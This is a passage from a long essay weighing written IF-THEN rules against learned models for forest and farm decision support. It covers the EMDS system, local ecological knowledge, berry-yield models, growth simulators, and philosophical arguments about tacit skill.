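These people were not experts, and a price formula is not a set of rules, so the size of the effect may not carry over to forestry, but the mechanism plausibly does. A forester who is following a trace about crown overlap may forget to look up and miss the nest. A cautious design would have her choose which tree to fell before she sees the program's choice, and would warn her when a tree is unlike those the rules were written for.

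Explanations can also make people too trusting. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bussone and colleagues of software that supports doctors' decisions. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent explanations avoided over-reliance but reduced trust. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of such user studies, which found that results on trust, understanding and joint performance were often inconsistent. The case that readable rules help users predict a system's output is therefore strong, but the case that they improve decisions is weak. Nobody can assume that they improve decisions without testing the particular system on its users.

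### When rules stop being readable

Ten lines is a small rule set compared with Pest Manager, which had about 250 rules, or Walker's merged knowledge base, which had more than 500 links. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), reasoning about a model's logic "becomes extremely hard" as rules and conditions multiply. Lists of the form "if, else if, else" add to the difficulty because a rule applies only when none of the rules above it do, so a reader has to check those as well. The paper cites an experiment in which people interpreted independent IF-THEN rules more accurately and quickly than such lists.

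A trace reduces reading because it lists only the rules that produced the advice, but a correction can affect rules that the trace omits. Suppose the harvesting program has a third rule: IF the ground is soft, THEN check the ditches for blockages. The forester's correction stops the program from calling frozen ground soft, so the program also stops recommending a ditch check after 42 mm of rain, and the stand may flood when the ground thaws. Adding the exception to rule 2 would have been safer, but the forester had no reason to know this because the ditch rule played no part in the advice she questioned.

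A rule may also be easy to read but impossible to check. For example, a ranger without a moisture probe can't tell whether the condition "IF the soil holds more than 32 per cent water" is met.

Von Gadow (1987), in *Developing Silvicultural Expert Consulting Systems for Commercial Timber Plantations*, wanted foresters to carry expert systems into the field, but the memory and processors of portable computers limited the size of the program. So he aimed to use as few rules as possible by finding a few key quantitative relationships for pruning and thinning.

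If the best number of trees per hectare falls as the trees grow taller, a separate rule for each metre of height from 10 to 30 would take 21 rules, which a single equation could replace. Phones have removed the limit on memory, but foresters still have limited patience for long sets of rules. However, the equation isn't necessarily easier to check. A forester can compare the rule for 18 metres with stands she knows, but she may not be able to tell whether an exponent is right. People also don't always prefer shorter rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), which collected nearly 3,000 judgements of learned rules from 390 people, criticises treating the shortest rule as the easiest to understand.

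### Explanations written after the decision

Supporters of learned models can reply that people don't need to read a model if they can ask it questions. A trace is useful only to someone who knows the program's vocabulary, whereas a language model can answer a farmer's follow-up questions in ordinary speech. Demand for such answers is large. According to *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026), the Farmer.Chat service has handled over 1.5 million queries in four countries, and many developing regions have fewer than one extension worker per thousand farmers.

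Learned models may also be more accurate than rules, and a rule's readability does little to make up for worse advice. Kulicki, Cabo and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Terrestrial Point Clouds for Forest Monitoring*, describe rule-based systems as predictable and transparent but say that fixed rules may not capture the variability of natural environments. They favour models that learn from data for interpreting laser scans, for example to separate leaves from wood or one tree from another.

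SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the inputs. If a model predicts a rice yield of 5.6 tonnes per hectare and its average prediction is 5.0, SHAP might split the 0.6 difference into +0.5 for heading date, +0.3 for temperature and −0.2 for phosphorus. These figures describe how the model used its inputs, but they do not establish that changing the phosphorus would change the yield.

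Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, used a language model to turn SHAP results into advice for farmers. They fitted a yield model to 66 records from 28 Japanese rice fields. The language model wrote recommendations from the SHAP chart, then ran further analyses and rewrote the recommendations ten times. Twelve crop scientists scored all 11 versions. The average score rose by about a third, peaked after three or four rewrites, then fell below its starting level. Later versions were longer and included more about costs, although the data contained no prices.

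A few rewrites improved the explanation considerably, at least in the opinion of scientists (no farmers took part). But the yield model stayed the same while its explanation changed ten times. The basic difference from a trace is that rewriting a generated explanation doesn't change the advice, whereas deleting a rule that appears in a trace does, unless other rules support the same conclusion. If a forester notices a mistake in the explanation, correcting it changes only the text, and someone still has to find out whether the model made the same mistake.

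A system that displays IF-THEN rules may not have used them to make its decision. Developers can fit a small set of rules to imitate a neural network and display those instead. The Japanese yield model did use rules, but it consisted of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of conditions up to ten deep. A person could read a single branch but not take in the whole model.

Farmers may not want to do the checking themselves. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a Ghanaian service in which a language model drafts advice and an extension officer checks it. The 36 farmers surveyed strongly agreed that knowing an officer had checked the advice increased their trust, and that a button for calling the officer increased it further. The paper concludes that fully automated advice lacks this credibility, but a survey can't establish that without including farmers who received unchecked advice. Farmers'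 trust is also not evidence that the advice was right. Still, the survey suggests that the officer needs readable rules more than the farmer does.

Little is known about whether fluent answers lead to better farming. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that development teams struggle even to judge whether a new language model would improve their service, and calls for user studies and eventually randomised trials.

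Developers could also combine the approaches. A learned model could measure the trees from a laser scan, written rules could choose among them, and a language model could put the trace into everyday words. The forester could check the measurements against the trees in front of her and open the trace if the wording seemed odd. The language model might still mistranslate a rule, but she could compare its wording with the rule itself.

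### Human-centred forestry

Holzinger, Schweier and colleagues (2024), in *From Industry 5.0 to Forestry 5.0*, argue that AI in forestry should support workers rather than replace them. They want a "human in the loop" who brings goals, understanding and common sense to the decision. For tree selection, they consider it too cumbersome for everyone with an interest in a stand to agree on each tree, so they propose involving these people when developers design the algorithm. The algorithm could then run in the field without further negotiation.

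This is a sensible way to settle goals, but it weakens the loop. People who agree to a rule in a meeting have not seen the stands where it will fail, as the frozen ground example shows. Field users still need a way to object, and someone has to collect their objections and revise the rules.

Holzinger and colleagues also discuss cable yarding, in which crews haul logs along a cable anchored to strong trees or stumps. The rules for picking anchors have to be simple because crews apply them quickly on site. They suggest using AI to develop more reliable rules and putting these in a phone app. The user would enter the maximum tension and point the phone at the forest, and the app would find suitable trees from their diameter and the angle of the cable. This design fits the evidence on readability well because it has few inputs and the crew can check each one. But it is still a proposal, and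 it would need to be tested to see whether crews notice a rotten anchor as often with the app as without it.

In *Integrating artificial intelligence to support systemic advances in silviculture*, Corona (2025) points out that forest managers often also have to justify their decisions to others, which is difficult if they cannot say how a model reached its advice. Corona therefore makes explanation methods designed for forestry a research priority. A trace can help managers justify a decision even if it does not improve it, because an inspector can compare the trace with the regulations.

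### Which forest systems stayed in use

By 1989 a catalogue listed about 100 computer systems for environmental management. *An Overview of the Ecosystem Management Decision-Support System* (Reynolds and Hessburg, 2014) reports that most systems of the 1980s dealt with narrow problems, such as how to tend one tree species or control one pest. Over the following decades, a much smaller number of general systems replaced them. Reynolds and Hessburg attribute this change to better computers and software, and to growing pressure on agencies to manage whole ecosystems. They developed a successful general system themselves, and their account is too broad to establish why users gave up any particular program.

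Developers typically hard-coded these early systems, writing the knowledge into the program itself. A forester who objected to a rule would have needed a programmer to change it. Easy correction depends on keeping the knowledge base separate from the program, which many forest systems apparently did not do.

Some programs reached the field. *An expert system to support site preparation decisions related to reforestation* describes one that predicted the ecological effects of preparing ground for replanting. Its parts on burning and machinery went into use in one forest region of British Columbia while the part on herbicides was still a prototype. Uptake seems to have been modest. *The role of knowledge management tools in supporting sustainable forest management* judges that expert systems can support every phase of forest planning, but calls the capabilities of such tools "thus-far underutilized".

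The US Forest Service's Ecosystem Management Decision Support system (EMDS) is the clearest example of a system that has lasted. Work on it began in 1994, and the first version came out in 1997. EMDS works with digital maps. Specialists write a logic model, which is a network of propositions such as "this watershed is in good condition". Each proposition depends on other propositions and ultimately on data. The program calculates how strongly the evidence supports each proposition and maps the results.

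The first version of the system used explicit logic, but Reynolds and Hessburg admit that it was essentially a black box because users could not see how it reached a conclusion. The second version, a year or two later, let users trace the reasoning on screen, and the developers report that interest rose significantly. Written rules therefore make a system transparent only if the interface displays them.

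The developers also found that users got confused when they tried to assess the land and set priorities for work in a single model. In 2002, version 3 split these tasks between a logic model for assessing the land and a decision model for setting priorities. The two tasks are easier to discuss separately, since the stand in the worst condition is not always the best place to spend money.

EMDS has also had steady institutional support. *Latest features of the ecosystem management decision support system, version 8.0* (Reynolds, Paplanus and colleagues, 2023) lists eight major versions up to 2022. Developers rewrote several of them, mainly to keep up with changes in the underlying mapping software. When the university institute that looked after EMDS closed in 2014, the Forest Service took it back and hired another company to continue the work. A narrow program written by one research team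 would probably not have survived either the software changes or the institute's closure.

EMDS is still free. The USDA Forest Service's *Ecosystem Management Decision Support system keeps getting better* (2022) describes how it was used to compare five management strategies for the Lake Tahoe Basin over the next 100 years. Since 2018, the agency has also used EMDS to assess the condition of all national forest land, and the results have gone into annual reports that reach Congress. Reynolds and colleagues call black boxes "a political liability" in work of such public interest.

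Transparency probably helped EMDS last, but so did its generality, the agency's money and constant maintenance. One case, described by its own developers, isn't enough to separate their effects. Most EMDS users are analysts and planners who have time to follow a diagram at a desk. Their experience is good evidence that traceable logic helps officials defend a decision, but much weaker evidence that rangers would read it in the field.

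## Do rules capture slow forest change better than models learned from data?

The main argument for using rules to forecast slow forest change is that rule writers can ask communities and forest services about fires, droughts and failed plantings they remember from before the records began. A data-driven model can learn only from what somebody recorded, and satellite records of forests go back only to the 1970s. The planners who used EMDS at Lake Tahoe compared strategies over 100 years, and many trees live longer than that. *Forest-Management Modelling* (Twery and Weiskittel, 2014) gives a range of 40 to 2,000 years and lists this long life among the reasons trees are so hard to predict.

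Berkes and colleagues describe how caribou disappeared from James Bay Cree hunting grounds in the 1910s, after what the Cree considered a wasteful slaughter. The lesson became part of Cree ethics and beliefs, and elders were still enforcing it two generations later, in the 1980s. A model fitted to caribou counts from the 1970s onwards would contain nothing about the slaughter, while an elder could explain it to a rule writer. However, a single event can't establish that hunting caused the disappearance, because caribou numbers also rise and fall over many decades for other reasons.

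### How much does a short record miss?

Suppose a site has the same 1 per cent chance of burning every year. The chance that it escapes fire for 40 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent, so a 40-year record of the site would probably contain no fires to train a model on. If the people living there could reliably recall the past 150 years, the chance that they knew of no fire would be 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent.

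Fire is rare at any one site, but models can still learn about it because modellers usually combine records from many sites. A 40-year record of 1,000 such sites should contain about 400 fires, which is plenty for estimating how often sites burn and for comparing burned sites with unburned ones. The Slovenian fire model that Džeroski describes was trained this way on roughly 700 fires.

Those 400 fires are less informative if the sites tend to burn in the same dry years. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of sites, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two sites. With 1,000 sites and a correlation of 0.1, this gives the equivalent of about 10 independent sites. The 400 fires would then provide about as much information on how often sites burn as 4 independent fires.

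Delayed effects are even harder to learn from data. If a change in the soil takes 60 years to affect the trees, a 40-year record contains no complete example, however many sites it covers. Ecologists often get round this by comparing stands of different ages, for example by treating stands that burned 20, 60 and 120 years ago as three stages in the life of one stand. But the oldest stand started growing in a cooler climate and perhaps before anyone fought fires, so today's young stands may never come to resemble it.

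A cause that changes everywhere at once creates a similar problem. If a government bans burning across a whole region, a model has no areas where burning continued to compare with those where it stopped.

Rana and Varshney (2021), in *Trustworthy Predictive Algorithms for Complex Forest System Decision-Making*, reviewed 81 articles and concluded that learned models fail to capture time lags, thresholds, feedback loops and regional variation in forests. They add that developers judge these models by how well they predict and do not design them to answer questions about causes. Algorithms have improved greatly since the review's search ended in spring 2020, but they still lack observations from early dates such as 1930.

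Most of these limits also apply to written rules, and the review did not compare rules with learned models. An IF-THEN rule about thinning, for example, contains no feedback loop unless someone writes one. Rana and Varshney also report that forest managers without decision support rely largely on personal values and impressions, and so make inconsistent decisions.

### What amla harvesters remembered

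*The use of traditional ecological knowledge in forest management* (Rist, Uma Shaanker and colleagues, 2010) compared local knowledge with field studies in southern India. Soliga people in a wildlife sanctuary in Karnataka collect and sell the fruit of amla, a name for two related tree species. A mistletoe has infected many of the trees, reducing their fruit and often killing them. Lucy Rist's thesis, *Assessing a Threat to Sustainable NTFP Harvest* (NTFP stands for non-timber forest product), reports that in 2006 a local assistant interviewed 47 people from 16 villages whose neighbours had identified them as established harvesters.

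The harvesters knew the current state of the trees well. On average they estimated that 57 per cent of amla trees were infected, and surveys found 51 per cent. They estimated that an infected tree lost 68 per cent of its fruit, while an earlier field study found a loss of about 44 per cent.

The surveys could not show what the forest had been like before. The harvesters all said that the mistletoe was native and had always been there, but that it became much more common after the Forest Department stopped fires about 20 years earlier. They said it had also spread from moist forest into dry scrub, where people had rarely or never seen it before.

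They also remembered a steep fall in the harvest. Compared with 15 years earlier, they collected 88.5 kg less per day and their season was 15 days shorter, which reduced each person's annual harvest by about 80 per cent. The official cooperative's records showed no such decline. Rist and colleagues conclude that assessments based on those records may be wrong, and Rist suggests that harvesters have hidden the decline by working harder. They now walk much further and take all the fruit from a tree, where they used to leave some.

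This explanation is incomplete, because the 80 per cent already includes each person's extra effort. For the total to hold steady, about five times as many people would have to be harvesting. Otherwise, some fruit must once have bypassed the cooperative, or the harvesters remember the past as better than it was. Rist had no old tree counts to check their memories against and notes that recall over long periods is generally unreliable.

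The harvesters were less accurate about processes they could not watch. Nine thought that wind spread the mistletoe, which is not feasible because its sticky seeds have to pass through an animal and land on a branch. Their answers also changed with the question. Some had seen rats eating the fruit, but nobody named rats when asked how the mistletoe spread. Rist therefore advises interviewers to ask people what they have seen and to treat their explanations with caution. This is a problem for rule writers, who need explanations to apply a rule in new conditions.

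The harvesters' explanation for the spread of the mistletoe is plausible, and Rist found early evidence that fire kills it over large areas. But other things changed at about the same time. Lantana, an invasive shrub, filled the forest, and Rist thinks its berries may attract the birds that spread mistletoe seeds. Commercial harvesting of amla had also begun in the early 1980s. People who lived through these changes in one forest can't separate their effects by timing alone, and neither could a model fitted to records from the same place. A comparison with a forest where burning continued would help. Two harvesters said that villagers in neighbouring Tamil Nadu burn the forest each summer, and one of them said the forests there have almost no mistletoe, but this was hearsay.

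Local people may also notice causes that researchers have not looked for. *Integrating Indigenous and scientific perspectives on environmental changes* (2022) compared two accounts of change in Quebec's boreal forests, one from interviews with land-use experts in two Indigenous communities and the other from the topics of published research. Both treated forestry as a major cause, but most of the issues concerning mines, hydropower and forest roads appeared only in the Indigenous account. Researchers may know more than they publish, but the topics they study influence which data exist for a model to learn from.

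### Foresters' estimates against measurements

A fair test would apply expert rules and a fitted model to the same plots and check both forecasts against what grew there decades later. *Modelling bilberry and cowberry yields in Finland* (Turtiainen 2015) makes part of this comparison. Some Finnish forest owners want good berry crops as well as timber, so planners need to predict how felling will affect the berries. Turtiainen and colleagues built some models from experts' opinions and others from measured berries, then ran them all on the same stands. The expert models encoded human knowledge, but as equations fitted to people's ratings rather than as IF-THEN rules.

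The table gives the results for cowberry in pine stands on rather poor soils. A correlation of 1 means that two models' predictions rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Source of the model | Correlation with the model from systematically placed plots | Correlation with the model from good berry sites |
|---|---|---|
| Experts comparing slides of stands | 0.56 | −0.12 |
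| Forest planners rating stands in the field | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Foresters answering a questionnaire | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Measurements on systematically placed plots | – | 0.52 |

The planners' model agreed with each measured model better than the two measured models agreed with each other, even though three planners had simply rated each stand from 0 to 10 during their normal fieldwork. Their ratings were also cheap to collect. For bilberry, all three expert models agreed closely with the model from systematic plots, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

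However, models can agree and still be inaccurate. The model from systematic plots explained only 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in measured yields, partly because so many plots had no berries. Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are similar in size. For the same pine stands, the model from systematic plots predicted less than 5 kg of cowberries per hectare, while the model from good berry sites predicted tens of kilograms. The comparison also did not follow any stand through time, and the models disagreed about how cowberry yields change as a stand ages. The one based on slides predicted large crops in old stands, while the one from good berry sites predicted the best crops soon after felling.

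The work also showed several problems with turning experts' opinions into a model. Some experts contradicted themselves when comparing pairs of slides, and removing the five least consistent raised the share of variation that the bilberry model explained from 28 to 36 per cent. Planners used the rating scale differently when judging cowberry. In the questionnaire, 266 foresters rated imaginary stands and then had to convert the top score into kilograms per hectare, which many found difficult. Differences between respondents, which a rule writer who interviewed only one of them would have missed, accounted for about a third of the variation that the questionnaire models left unexplained.

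Succession, in which one kind of forest gives way to another, is a better example of slow change. Planners in boreal Ontario forecast it using both practitioners' experience and published research. Each source can be drawn as a network of forest types, with arrows showing the possible changes and how many years each takes. Some of the practitioners' networks agree well with the research, and others agree poorly. Where they disagree, either source could be wrong, or both may be right about different places. *Structure and Dynamics of Boreal Forest Stands in the Duck Mountains, Manitoba* (Hamel and Kenkel, 2001) cites growing evidence that boreal succession follows several pathways, so two foresters may have watched different ones.

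Experts are most useful where data are scarcest, but nobody can check their knowledge there because the data are missing. Doyon, Sturtevant and colleagues (2012) studied central Labrador in *Assessing knowledge ambiguity in the creation of a model*. They explain that in remote areas with little history of logging, reliable data on how the vegetation responds may be scarce, while local foresters collectively know a good deal about it. They recommend using expert models alongside models based on data.

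### Simulators built on known processes

Forecasters don't have to choose between rules from people and patterns from records. They can also simulate the processes that make a forest grow. One common type, the gap model, follows every tree on a small plot and repeats four steps for each simulated year:

1. Calculate how much light reaches each tree past its taller neighbours.
2. Work out each tree's growth by reducing the maximum for its species according to light, warmth and water.
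3. Remove some trees at random, with a higher chance of death for those that have grown slowly.
4. Add seedlings of the species that can survive in the remaining light.

Suppose a spruce could thicken by 5 mm a year under ideal conditions. If limited light reduces this to 60 per cent, and temperature reduces the result to 90 per cent, the tree grows 5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 2.7 mm. To explore a hotter climate, the user can lower the temperature factor to 0.7, which reduces growth to 2.1 mm. This requires no record of spruce growing on that plot in that climate. Repeating the calculation each year produces succession, as shade-tolerant species gradually replace the others.

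The forecast still depends on the factors being right. *Concepts, theories and models of succession in the boreal forest* reports that models built from data have been criticised as inflexible and limited by the quality and coverage of those data, but points out that simulators assume their designers adequately understand the processes. Both kinds of model need continual testing. Small errors also accumulate. If a simulator makes a stand a further 1 per cent too large each year, the simulated stand will be roughly twice its true size after 70 years. If a model of berries or wildlife uses that stand as input, the error carries over into its results. *Multi-objective forest landscape projection modelling* (2005) discusses how errors spread through linked models.

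Turtiainen combined the approaches by simulating the growth and periodic thinning of a pine stand in Motti, a Finnish simulator, then using the berry models to predict the crop at each age. This exposed faults that were not apparent from the models' correlations. Many field studies have found that bilberries benefit from thinning, but the model fitted to systematic plots predicted no effect. The cowberry model, based on experts' comparisons of slides, predicted a slight fall after thinning in pure pine, which also contradicted the field evidence. Simulating a century of growth can therefore reveal a rule's implausible consequences long before observations of a real forest could, but only to someone who knows what to expect.

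*DigiForest* (Camurri, Tomelleri and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example of such a combination, a European project of the same name. Legged robots and drones scan a forest from below the canopy, and software identifies and measures each tree. A decision-support system then forecasts growth and the effect of a possible thinning. The operator decides what to do and authorises each cut by a semi-autonomous harvester. The team tested the technology in Finland, the UK and Switzerland, but the paper presents the decision-support system only as an initial case study.

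The project mainly improves the starting data for forecasts. Forest managers usually survey, plan and fell in a cycle of five to ten years, and Camurri and colleagues report growing pressure to shorten it as the climate changes. Their legged robot covers a hectare in 20 to 30 minutes and measures trunk diameters to within 2 to 3 cm. A tree that thickens by 4 mm a year needs five to seven and a half years to grow that much, so more frequent scans would not reliably show the growth of a single tree. They could show the average growth of many trees, provided the errors are not mostly in the same direction. Frequent scans would also reveal sudden losses to storms or beetles. But the records begin with the first scan, so forecasts still have to rely on old inventories, memory and the theory in the simulator for earlier decades.

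### When the forest outgrows the rule

The main objection to inherited rules is that the conditions they were based on may no longer exist. The climate changes, new pests arrive, and decades of fire suppression alter what grows beneath the trees, but a written rule still prescribes the same action. Berkes and colleagues acknowledge that changing conditions have made some traditional practices harmful.

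Harvesters in the amla forest recalled that fires used to pass through every year, burning only grass and herbs and killing mistletoe without harming the amla trees. A rule writer visiting in 1980 might well have recorded "IF mistletoe is spreading, THEN burn the undergrowth." By 2006 lantana had replaced the grass, and it burns much more fiercely. One harvester warned that if people used fire against the mistletoe, "the whole forest will burn due to Lantana". Only 21 per cent of harvesters' suggestions favoured fire, while 45 per cent favoured cutting infected branches. A system using the 1980 rule would still recommend burning, even though the harvesters had revised their view.

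Adding "AND the undergrowth is grass" to the rule would have prevented the mistake, but hardly anyone would have thought to mention it in 1980, when the undergrowth was always grass. Recording the reason for a rule is therefore especially valuable. If the knowledge base also included the explanation that the fires were safe because grass burns low, a user who saw lantana could infer that the advice no longer held.

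Learned models become outdated too. Suppose a warmer climate shortens the average interval between fires from 100 years to 40. The chance of at least one fire at a site in the next 40 years rises from 33 to 64 per cent. Five years after the change, refitting the model to the latest 40 years of data would give an average interval of about 84 years, because 35 of those years come from the old climate. Giving recent years more weight would bring the estimate closer to 40 but base it on fewer fires.

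Wide monitoring would still detect this change sooner than local memory. With 1,000 sites that burn independently, the number of fires would rise from about 10 a year to about 25, which an agency could notice within a year or two. A community with one site might wait decades for its next fire. Monitoring can show that a rule needs review, even if it can't supply a better one. Changes that interact are harder to spot. Neary, Mayor and colleagues (2024), in *Boreal forest succession*, regard the interaction between disturbances as the key to understanding how boreal forests develop. Separate rules for fire and insects may both fail when one disturbance follows the other.

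### Revising rules as the forest changes

Berkes and colleagues argue that many traditional systems already work like adaptive management, in which managers treat each action as a test, observe the result and adjust what they do next. Cree hunters ideally rest each beaver-trapping area on a four-year cycle. They also rotate their fishing areas, moving on when the same effort brings in fewer fish.

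A rule such as "IF the catch for the same effort falls, THEN rest the area" should stay useful longer than a fixed quota, because it responds to the current state of the lake. It gives a direction (fish less) without requiring anyone to predict the right number of fish to catch. It can still fail if better nets keep the catch high while the stock shrinks, just as harder work may have hidden the decline of the amla harvest.

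People sometimes also have to revise the belief behind a rule. Inshore cod fishers in Newfoundland traditionally saw a shortage of fish as natural and temporary. That belief became wrong as the offshore fleet grew, and the fishers began to realise that fishing itself could make the stock fail. They could not convince the fishery's managers, who were preoccupied with the offshore catch and missed the warning signs until the stock collapsed.

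To support this kind of revision, a rule base would have to store more than conditions and conclusions. The entry for burning in the amla forest might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | IF mistletoe is spreading among amla trees AND the undergrowth is grass and herbs, THEN burn the undergrowth in summer |
| Reason | Fire in grass stays low, so it kills mistletoe and spares adult trees |
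| Source and dates | Soliga harvesters interviewed in 2006, describing fires up to about 1986 |
| Known limits | Unsafe where lantana is common; may kill amla seedlings |
| Expected result | Most mistletoe dies and nearly all adult amla trees survive |
| Review | After every burn, and at least every five years, by a named group of harvesters and foresters |

The expected result protects against conditions nobody thought to list. If a burn kills adult trees, the group should suspend the rule before it knows why. Somebody also has to count the surviving mistletoes and trees, preferably in both burned and unburned plots, because otherwise the effects of a wet year could be confused with those of the burn. The line about seedlings came from researchers, who suspect that fire kills many young amla trees. No harvester raised this risk to the species. Rist also found that harvesters overstated how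 well fire controls mistletoe. The reviewers therefore need field measurements as well as local experience, and Rist proposes that harvesters, scientists and forest managers run such experiments together.

Deciding what counts as a bad result can be difficult. *Emulation or Degradation?* (Malcolm, Boan and Ray, 2025) evaluates forest management in north-eastern Ontario and suggests keeping key features of a forest within the range of its natural variation. It notes that experts still disagree about the baselines and thresholds for degradation. If the reviewers take today's forest as normal, they may approve a rule that lets it decline slowly.

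The reviewers also need the power to change what people do. At the time of Rist's interviews, the Forest Department had banned fire and discouraged harvesters from cutting infected branches, because it considered cutting destructive. *Managing mistletoes* found that cutting may increase fruit production through new shoots and reduce the risk of infection, though it would not control the mistletoe by itself. Some harvesters cut branches anyway, but only on trees that were bearing fruit, and they knew the mistletoe would spread back from the other trees. One said people would do the job properly if the department paid them.

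## Which parts of forest skill cannot be written down?

The entry for burning mistletoe in the amla forest lists the conditions, the reason and the expected result. Someone who had never lit a fire in grass could memorize it and still be unable to do the burn. Michael Polanyi, Gilbert Ryle and the brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus each offered an explanation for this gap. Their arguments rest on different premises, and none of them quite proves that skill cannot be encoded, though they are often grouped together as proof of it.

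### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, points out that a cyclist knows how to keep her balance but can't say how she does it, and may have an entirely wrong idea of it. In his account, a skilled person relies on many small particulars, such as the movements of single muscles, while attending to the whole performance. Nobody can rely on a particular and attend fully to it at the same time. A batsman who looks at the bat, for example, misses the ball. He concludes that people know these particulars only through the performance they contribute to, and so can't list them.

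Polanyi applies the same account to recognition. A witness might know a suspect's face at once, but when British police built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, the result was only one clue among others. He thinks people identify plant and animal species in a similar way and can learn to do so only by practising under a teacher. A forester who sees at a glance that a beech is failing presumably relies on leaf colour, twigs and the outline of the crown without attending to any of them.

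A program has no attention to divide, however, so listing the particulars of a skill can't spoil its performance. Polanyi also accepts that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, which may help in training. He replies that they are always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered every fragment still has to find the knack of combining them. That is plausible for learners, but an engineer may be able to program the combination too. Polanyi's argument is therefore a strong objection to asking a forester to list her cues, but a much weaker objection to having someone else identify them.

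His point about definitions is harder to answer. He argues that definitions of things in the world eventually depend on pointing at examples, and that the learner has to work out what the examples have in common. Walker's informants, for instance, defined a species by pointing at one. A knowledge base can store the species name, but a user who has never seen the tree still can't apply the rule.

### The skill of applying a rule

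A forester who follows a rule to keep vigorous trees has to judge which trees are vigorous. A second rule could define vigour by crown density, but then she has to judge density. Ryle (1945) argues in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that this problem is general. If acting intelligently always required consulting a rule first, then consulting the rule, which people can also do well or badly, would require another rule, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle imagines a poor chess player who memorises every maxim a good player can offer and still plays badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position.

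The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the regress with three premises:

- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
- Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- To use a fact, a person must first contemplate it.

Contemplating a fact is itself something a person does, so it requires knowing how to contemplate, which means contemplating another fact, and so on. Ryle rejected the premise that knowing how is knowing a fact, but a critic can reject either of the other premises. Carl Ginet pointed out that people use what they know without contemplating it, as when they leave a room and turn the doorknob without contemplating how doors open. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson held that only intentional acts require knowing how, and people often contemplate a fact without intending to. Ryle's defenders can answer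 that he was making a narrower claim, which is the one that matters to a rule writer. According to the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he was arguing that intelligent action doesn't need guidance from recipes or similar instructions.

Expert systems stop the regress by keeping the inference engine separate from the rules. Ryle borrows a puzzle from Lewis Carroll about a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but doesn't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds another premise, "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", which the pupil accepts, but he still doesn't see that the conclusion follows. Similarly, adding the rule "IF a rule's conditions hold, THEN accept its conclusion" to a knowledge base would achieve nothing unless the engine already worked that way. The engine draws the conclusion without needing another rule. The difficulty returns when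 a user has to decide whether a particular tree's bark counts as thick before any rule can apply.

Ryle says it is always possible in principle to explain why skilled people tend to succeed, but he thinks stated rules mainly help learners and calls them "banisters for toddlers". Carlotta Pavese, one of his modern opponents, ends up close to him on what rules can do in practice. According to the encyclopedia, she compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into operations that the system can already perform. By that standard, "fell the neighbour that presses hardest on this crown" is a complete instruction for an experienced marker and nearly useless to a visitor.

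### Do experts still use the beginner's rules?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, make the bolder claim that experts normally follow no rules. They illustrate five stages of learning with driving. The novice changes gear at a speed the instructor has given. The advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine. The competent driver chooses a plan, such as getting there fast, and uses it to decide what to ignore. The proficient driver feels at once that she is taking a wet bend too fast but has to work out what to do about it. The expert eases off the accelerator without having to work it out.

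If this is right, an interviewer who asks an expert for rules will get the ones the expert learned as a student and no longer uses. A forester might recite the spacing table from her forestry course. A program built on such rules could outperform a beginner, because it is fast and retains every rule, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus say it would be "at best competent".

Much of their evidence comes from chess. In one experiment, the international master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that good players need little conscious calculation to find a good move. But the experiment can't rule out that he was using something like rules without being aware of it.

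Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, compares this account with two rivals. Barbara Montero and C. D. A. Evans hold that chess experts consciously use rules, some of them very specific, and can give reasons for their moves. Gobet's own theory, developed with Philippe Chassy, combines conscious search with a large store of familiar patterns, many of them linked to actions, such as "Given an open line, put a rook on it". Such a link has the form of an IF-THEN rule even when the player can't report it. If foresters' skill is like this, it may include rules that could be written down but that foresters can't state in an interview.

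Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) reply that Gobet misrepresents the theory, which allows experts to deliberate when they are unsure. The reply is fair, since Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe experts who test their first impression by trying to see the situation another way. But it also weakens the theory's contrast between experts and people who reason.

The prediction about performance has held up less well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that its builders had largely written by hand. So a program can outperform experts without copying how they think. But a chess program starts with a complete description of the board, and nobody has a complete description of a forest. Daume and Robertson's rules for thinning still came close to 56 per cent, the rate at which another forester repeated his own choices. That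 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that written rules capture only a beginner's forestry.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus also warn that demanding explicit reasons can favour the wrong people. In court, a ballistics expert who simply recognises which gun fired a bullet will lose to one who can talk about individual marks, regardless of who has the better judgement. An agency that accepts only traceable reasons for felling a tree similarly risks favouring foresters who can explain their choices over those with better judgement.

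### Untold, bodily and shared knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that "tacit" covers three different things. Separating them is a useful way to test what a rule writer can hope to encode.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that the listener needs it. For example, amla harvesters in 1980 would probably not have mentioned the condition that the undergrowth was grass. A better interview could have brought it out. Daume and Robertson's program missed the bird's nest because it lacked data, which is a different problem.

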